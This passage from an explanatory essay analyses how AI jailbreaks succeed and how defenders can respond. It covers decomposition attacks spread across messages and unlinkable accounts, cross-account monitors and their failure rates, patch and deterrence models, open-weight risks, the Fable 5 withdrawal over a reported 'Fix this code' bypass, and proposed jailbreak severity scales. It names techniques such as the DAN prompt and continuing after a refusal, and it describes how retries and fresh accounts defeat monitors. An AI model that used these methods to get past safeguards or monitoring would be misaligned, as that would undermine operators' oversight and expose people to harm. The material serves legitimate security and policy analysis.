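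A stateless defence judges each message alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier messages. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that a stateless defence can't be both completely safe and useful against such attacks. The proof assumes there is at least one message that an honest user needs answered in one conversation, but whose answer would complete something harmful in another.

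A defence that uses only the current message has to treat both conversations alike. If it answers with probability a, it helps the honest user and the attacker with equal probability a. To be completely safe it must set a to zero, and then the honest user gets no help. Storing a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that reveals the attacker may be older.

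No deployed system is completely safe. An operator who accepts some failures can still do well with a stateless defence if few messages are ambiguous. The theorem rules out a perfect filter for single messages, but it doesn't establish how often an imperfect one will fail.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that memory can be enough. The defence keeps a running summary of the conversation and refuses whenever an answer could lead to harm. This works under four conditions:

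- The summary always separates conversations in which an answer is safe from those in which it isn't.
- Honest users never need an answer at a point where it could complete an attack.
- Refusing every request causes no harm.
- When honest users' conversations look the same to the defence, one answer can help them all.

The second condition is the most questionable, because it excludes cases where an honest user and an attacker have had exactly the same conversation, so the system can't use memory to tell them apart.

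The summary can be small. If m parts matter, the defence may need to distinguish 2^m combinations, but it can record which parts it has seen in m bits. When m = 30, 30 bits cover about a billion combinations. Recognising a harmful combination can be much harder. If any set of parts could be the harmful one, the defence may have to check every set of the parts it has seen. But it only has to check all those parts together, once, if adding a part never makes a harmful set harmless.

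Small errors can also add up over a long conversation. If the defence mistakes an unsafe point for a safe one at most 1% of the time, its chance of failing at least once in 20 messages could be as high as 20%.

La Malfa and colleagues trained three small open models to resist attacks spread over a conversation. On the WildJailbreak test set, the attack success rate against a Qwen model fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. The tradeoff was worse for a Gemma model, where attack success fell only from 42.1% to 36.2% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

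### Watching many accounts together

Remembering one conversation doesn't help the defender when the attacker sends each part of the attack from a different account. Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind for difficult hacking exercises. An ordinary monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught it only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

One monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine the suspicious groups. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one, it caught 65.8% of attacks and refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The grouping monitor also detected attacks earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

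A false positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals in a million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic bans. Real services also have much more harmless traffic per attack, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as that traffic grew. It would be more realistic to use the monitor to choose which accounts to review.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused versions of the same attack after switching accounts.

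A new account helps the attacker less if they reuse ideas from earlier accounts. Suppose q is 5% on the first account and 50% on every later one because the operator now recognises the attack. Each later account then has only a 0.2% chance of success, and the attacker needs about 500 accounts on average instead of 51. The formula for A accounts assumes that every account starts fresh, so it overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps using the same ideas.

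### Accounts that nobody can link

The opposite case is an attacker whose accounts can't be linked to each other. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues worked out how well any defence could do against such an attacker. Their ideal defender has unlimited computing power, sees every request so far, and knows which requests come from the same account and exactly which part of a harmful task each one supplies. But it doesn't know who will combine the answers, and honest users ask for the same parts as the attacker.

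To disrupt a task, the defender has to block one of its parts. It can't tell the attacker's request for that part from the honest ones, so it has to block them all. Let D be the number of honest requests it would lose by doing this for every task, always choosing the part that the fewest honest users want. If the defender is willing to lose only B honest requests on average, and the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee across all tasks is:

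1 − B/D

The team tested this on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same parts. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the honest requests, or 17.5%. If the defender may block only 1% of them, the attacker still succeeds about 94% of the time.

The defender does much better if honest requests keep coming from familiar accounts while the attacker's come from new ones. By being more suspicious of new accounts, the defender can then stop every attack while blocking 0.8% of honest requests. But this protection depends on the attacker having only one attempt at each part. If the defender can block at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each part, and 92% with sixteen. The attacker also learns from each reply what gets through, while the defender never finds out whether a block stopped an attacker or an honest user.

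Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, including a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. No defence within these limits withstood retries. On kinds of task that were new to them, the defences within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

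These results look much worse than Brown and colleagues', but Brown's team hid attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations, while Sun's team surrounded them with honest requests for exactly the same things. With only one such honest request per attacker request, the best defence within the limits held the attack success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate reached 84% by the fifth. Nobody has published how often honest users of a real service ask for the same parts as attackers, so it is unclear which test is closer to practice.

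The limits apply only while new identities and retries are free and the defender has no other evidence of who is working together. Sun and colleagues suggest payments, rate limits, reliable links between accounts and control over how people use the answers. Payments and rate limits make it harder to open accounts and make repeated attempts, which is also what makes bans effective.

### What a patch takes away

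A banned attacker loses the account but keeps everything learned from it, though a patch can make that knowledge useless. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an attacker who has to beat several defences and, after beating one, can get past it every time. Each attempt risks detection, and when the defender detects the attacker, it repairs every defence the attacker has broken.

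Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts to beat on average, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Lohn calculates a less than 5% chance that any attacker gets through all 15 defences. This estimate is far too low because Lohn assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, when most of those who get through need fewer.

By the reasoning behind p/(p + q), an attacker has about a 51% chance of beating each defence before detection, and a 0.0045% chance of beating all 15. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five would get through on average, so the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Lohn's broader conclusion that a few extra independent defences can make up for a huge number of attackers still holds after the correction. With 22 defences instead of 15, the chance that at least one attacker gets through falls below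 5%.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that patching can in principle fix every vulnerability if the set of attacks is finite and three conditions hold. Each attack that still works must have at least some fixed chance of being discovered in every round of testing, repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them.

The time needed to close every attack depends mostly on how much each patch covers. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100, and testers come across one attack at random in each round. Closing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each patch stops only the attack found, but about 29 if it stops the whole family. Longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks, though, so some may always remain even if the defender eventually fixes every known one.

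### When the attacker gives up

An attacker may stop searching long before the defender has fixed everything, because searching is no longer worth the effort. In the second half of their October 2026 paper, Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a flaw. The defender first chooses the rate m at which it discovers flaws and the rate μ at which it repairs one after a break-in. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an effort level a, which finds the flaw at the rate ra. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), which has the same form as p/(p + q).

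After a break-in, the flaw stays usable for an average time of 1/μ and is worth v to the attacker per unit of time. Effort costs c per unit. The attacker's expected profit is:

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first bit of effort earns the most, at a rate of vr/(mμ) for each unit. If that is no more than c, no amount of effort is worthwhile. The defender therefore deters the attack when:

mμ ≥ vr/c

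In Majumdar and Chavan's example, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the attacker gives up once the product of the defensive rates m and μ reaches 4. When both rates are 1, the attacker searches and succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling one rate lowers this to 29%, and doubling both makes the attacker give up. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks.

Deterrence fails when attacks become too cheap. If the attacker's costs fall to an eighth of their original level, the product has to reach 32. At the prices in one of the paper's experiments, the defender's best option is then to spend all its extra money on faster repair. This cuts the length of break-ins by more than half, but the attacker still gets in about 73% of the time.

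The defender may also decide against deterrence, which is worth the money only if faster discovery or repair is cheap enough compared with the losses from an attack. In another of the paper's examples, both are fairly expensive, and the defender's best choice is to improve each a little and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

Fast repair reduces the attacker's expected profit only if the attacker earns more the longer the flaw stays open. Someone who copies one valuable file gets its full value at once, so the defender can reduce the expected profit only by finding the flaw before the break-in. To be deterred, the attacker also has to know how good the defender is and care about the cost, and a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge may not do either.

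### Attackers with no account to lose

Someone who plants a prompt injection has no account for the operator to ban, but the operator can block the injected text. Other agents may keep reading it until then. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each reading, and each reading leads to a block with probability q, the attack succeeds p/q times on average by the time the operator blocks the text. With p = 10% and q = 2%, that is five successes. The attacker can then plant a new text, often with almost no effort or expense.

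Attackers who use prompt injection also learn little from failed attempts. They get better feedback by testing their attacks on their own accounts, but the operator can then ban them like any other user.

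## Where is one success really enough?

Bans, patches and alarms limit what an attacker can do next. They help much less if the first success has already caused the harm, or if thousands of people can repeat it before the operator reacts, and they don't help at all if the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose an attack causes a loss S at the moment it succeeds, and a further loss v for every hour until the defender stops it. After t hours the total loss is:

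S + vt

If a successful attack causes an immediate loss of $10,000 and a further $9,000 for each hour before the response, responding in one hour instead of ten cuts the total loss from $100,000 to $19,000. If the immediate loss is $90,000 and the hourly loss is $1,000, the same improvement only cuts the total to $91,000. The saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once is nearly true when almost all of the loss is immediate, or when the attacker finishes before any response can start.

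A defender can make only some stolen secrets useless. Hugging Face could revoke its stolen credentials, but it had no way to make its stolen source code useless.

Payments are in between, because the victim may get the money back. A shop whose agent pays the same refund twice, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, could cancel the second payment if it held refunds for a day before sending them. So the operator partly controls how much of the loss is immediate.

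A developer can't take back dangerous instructions once a jailbreaker has saved them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. The user already has the answer by then, so a flag can only help prevent later dangerous answers.

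Stopping an attacker partway is still useful when the attacker needs a lot of help. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude against about thirty organisations, doing so could protect the organisations the attackers hadn't yet broken into, though it couldn't recover anything they had already stolen.

Instructions also don't cause the final harm by themselves. Someone who has learned how to make a weapon still has to obtain materials and get the process to work. A supplier or the police may notice and intervene, even though the model's operator can no longer do so.

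### A jailbreak that other people can copy

The best-known early jailbreak of ChatGPT was a prompt called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, classifies it as universal. Users could add it to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking or biological weapons, and the model would answer.

Only the person who writes a jailbreak prompt has to experiment, because everyone else can paste it. If an expert spends seven hours writing one and 1,000 people use it, the work averages about 25 seconds per user.

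Bans rarely stop people who copy a reliable method, so the damage depends mostly on how long the method keeps working. Suppose 200 people a day try a published jailbreak and half succeed. A developer who patches it in two days allows 200 successes, and one who takes a month allows 3,000.

Developers don't always fix reported jailbreaks quickly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads a non-profit that tests models for several developers (FAR.AI), complains that developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee to act on it. Gleave adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A researcher who gets no response may publish the method to force a repair, but attackers can then use it until the repair is made.

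### One attack, many products

Many companies build products on the same few models. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own apps and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a jailbreak that works on the model may work in thousands of products the attacker has never seen. The attacker's gain still depends on the product. A jailbroken shopping assistant may only write something embarrassing, while the same prompt could do real damage through an agent with access to a company's servers.

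A shared model also helps the defender, because the developer can fix it once for everybody. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers didn't have to install anything.

Some attacks also work on models from other developers. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* presents an interview about jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. An attacker can therefore test attacks in private, but success there doesn't reliably carry over. In the contest that NIST described, attacks that worked on weak models often failed on stronger ones.

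The bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and gives more points to those that work more widely. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested developers whose models are affected, and another 15% on the share of tested models affected. If five developers' models are tested, a jailbreak that works on models from all five gets two more points for the developer share than one that works on a single developer's models.

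An attacker who only wants an answer needs one weak model, not a method that works on every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a FAR.AI test of what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. If Gemini can do what the attacker wants, the price is under $300, however well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their own models. Their safeguards matter most for tasks that only their models can do.

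### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on their own machines. For an attacker who runs it offline, the chance of a ban (q) is zero, so p/(p + q) equals 1. An attacker who keeps trying is therefore certain to succeed if each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The developer never sees the attempts, and releasing a patched version doesn't change the copies people already have.

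An attacker who runs an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the classifiers that a commercial service would add and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. In a December 2025 talk, Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute had seen much less progress where attackers could change a model's weights directly, because they can remove any guardrails. According to a summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies didn't explain that figure in the talk, so it is only a rough guide.

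An attacker can't easily fill a gap in the model's knowledge, which developers can create by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried this for biological threats on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, and filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who finds the right documents can partly make up for the filtering.

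Filtering should work best for specialised facts that few people need. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers rely on much the same knowledge of code as the programmers who fix it.

Some defences against prompt injection remain when a model's weights are open. A company that runs an email assistant on a downloaded model can still restrict its tools, read its logs and hold outgoing messages. The attacker can practise on an exact copy of the model but doesn't get a copy of the company's filters and permissions.

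### The withdrawal of Fable 5

If one jailbreak is a serious harm in itself, every leading model has already failed, because the institute has jailbroken every model it tested. In June 2026, a dispute over whether a single jailbreak is that serious led to two models being taken offline.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. A jailbreak was disclosed in Fable 5's launch documents. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had developed one for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

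Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a well-known weakness of nearly all language models and doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. In the company's view, a real jailbreak would have to get past those classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

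The government received a different finding, that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the technique involved just three words, "Fix this code".

At about 5:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

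The government cited national security. According to CNAS, officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, and the order followed when Anthropic didn't immediately fix it and disable access. CNAS also says researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, so officials may have had more than one report. Amazon didn't confirm its part. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). Neither CNAS nor Anthropic's later account connects the order to Pliny's claim.

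Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight models that no export order can withdraw.

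The government and Anthropic were therefore counting different things as a success. The government treated the bypass as grounds for action because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic counted a bypass only if it gave an attacker something that existing tools did not.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, mostly took Anthropic's side. She agreed that the technique was easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Willison quotes her argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic had shown her the report but, she said, was not paying her.

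Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could help them, because the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. In other code, the same three words might have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that Haiku 4.5 would have missed.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier may affect which model answers more than it affects what the user can learn.

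A few reports of a bypass were enough to leave users without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, whether or not the bypass would have helped any attacker.

### Grading jailbreaks

The announcement that Fable 5 would return also proposed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful, and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but fall within the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

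The draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking came soon afterwards. Anthropic scores its four criteria as follows:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
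| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The sum determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational. Graders can raise the level afterwards, for example if no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it.

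Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated critical, while help with an attack that common tutorials already teach is rated informational.

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would be high. If the method found nothing else, its breadth score would be zero, which would lower the total. Graders could still raise the level because the flaw is critical, hard to discover and present in so much software.

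Now suppose the same jailbreak gets a model to find the same flaw today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its severity is informational, however easily it works. The model's output is the same in both cases, so by this reasoning a jailbreak's severity depends partly on what everyone else can already do.

Amazon's finding shows how much the rating depends on the first criterion, capability gain. A technique of three ordinary words would score high for ease and discoverability, and it may well work on many programs. It would be rated informational only if the capability gain is zero, as Anthropic's own tests suggest. Anthropic drafted the scale after this dispute, and its decisive criterion is the one on which the company had defended itself.

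The point serves Anthropic's interests, but CNAS had also made it before Anthropic's proposal appeared. One of CNAS's four criteria is whether the unlocked ability was already available. Another is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task, which Anthropic's scale doesn't score separately.

However, if jailbreaks are scored by how much they add to existing tools, a jailbreak that gets dangerous help from one model scores low when another developer's model already gives the same help for $300. Each developer could then point to the others as a reason not to hurry, even though attackers would be worse off if all the developers fixed the problem.

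Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that the companies being graded would own the scale. It also criticises the lack of context, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot. The article compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, which US federal agencies used for years to decide what to fix first, although it ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. Its author would prefer the scale to merge with a rival one from the security organisation OWASP, and discloses being a founding member of that project.

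By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The forum is an association of AI developers, so the objection about ownership also applies to its proposal.
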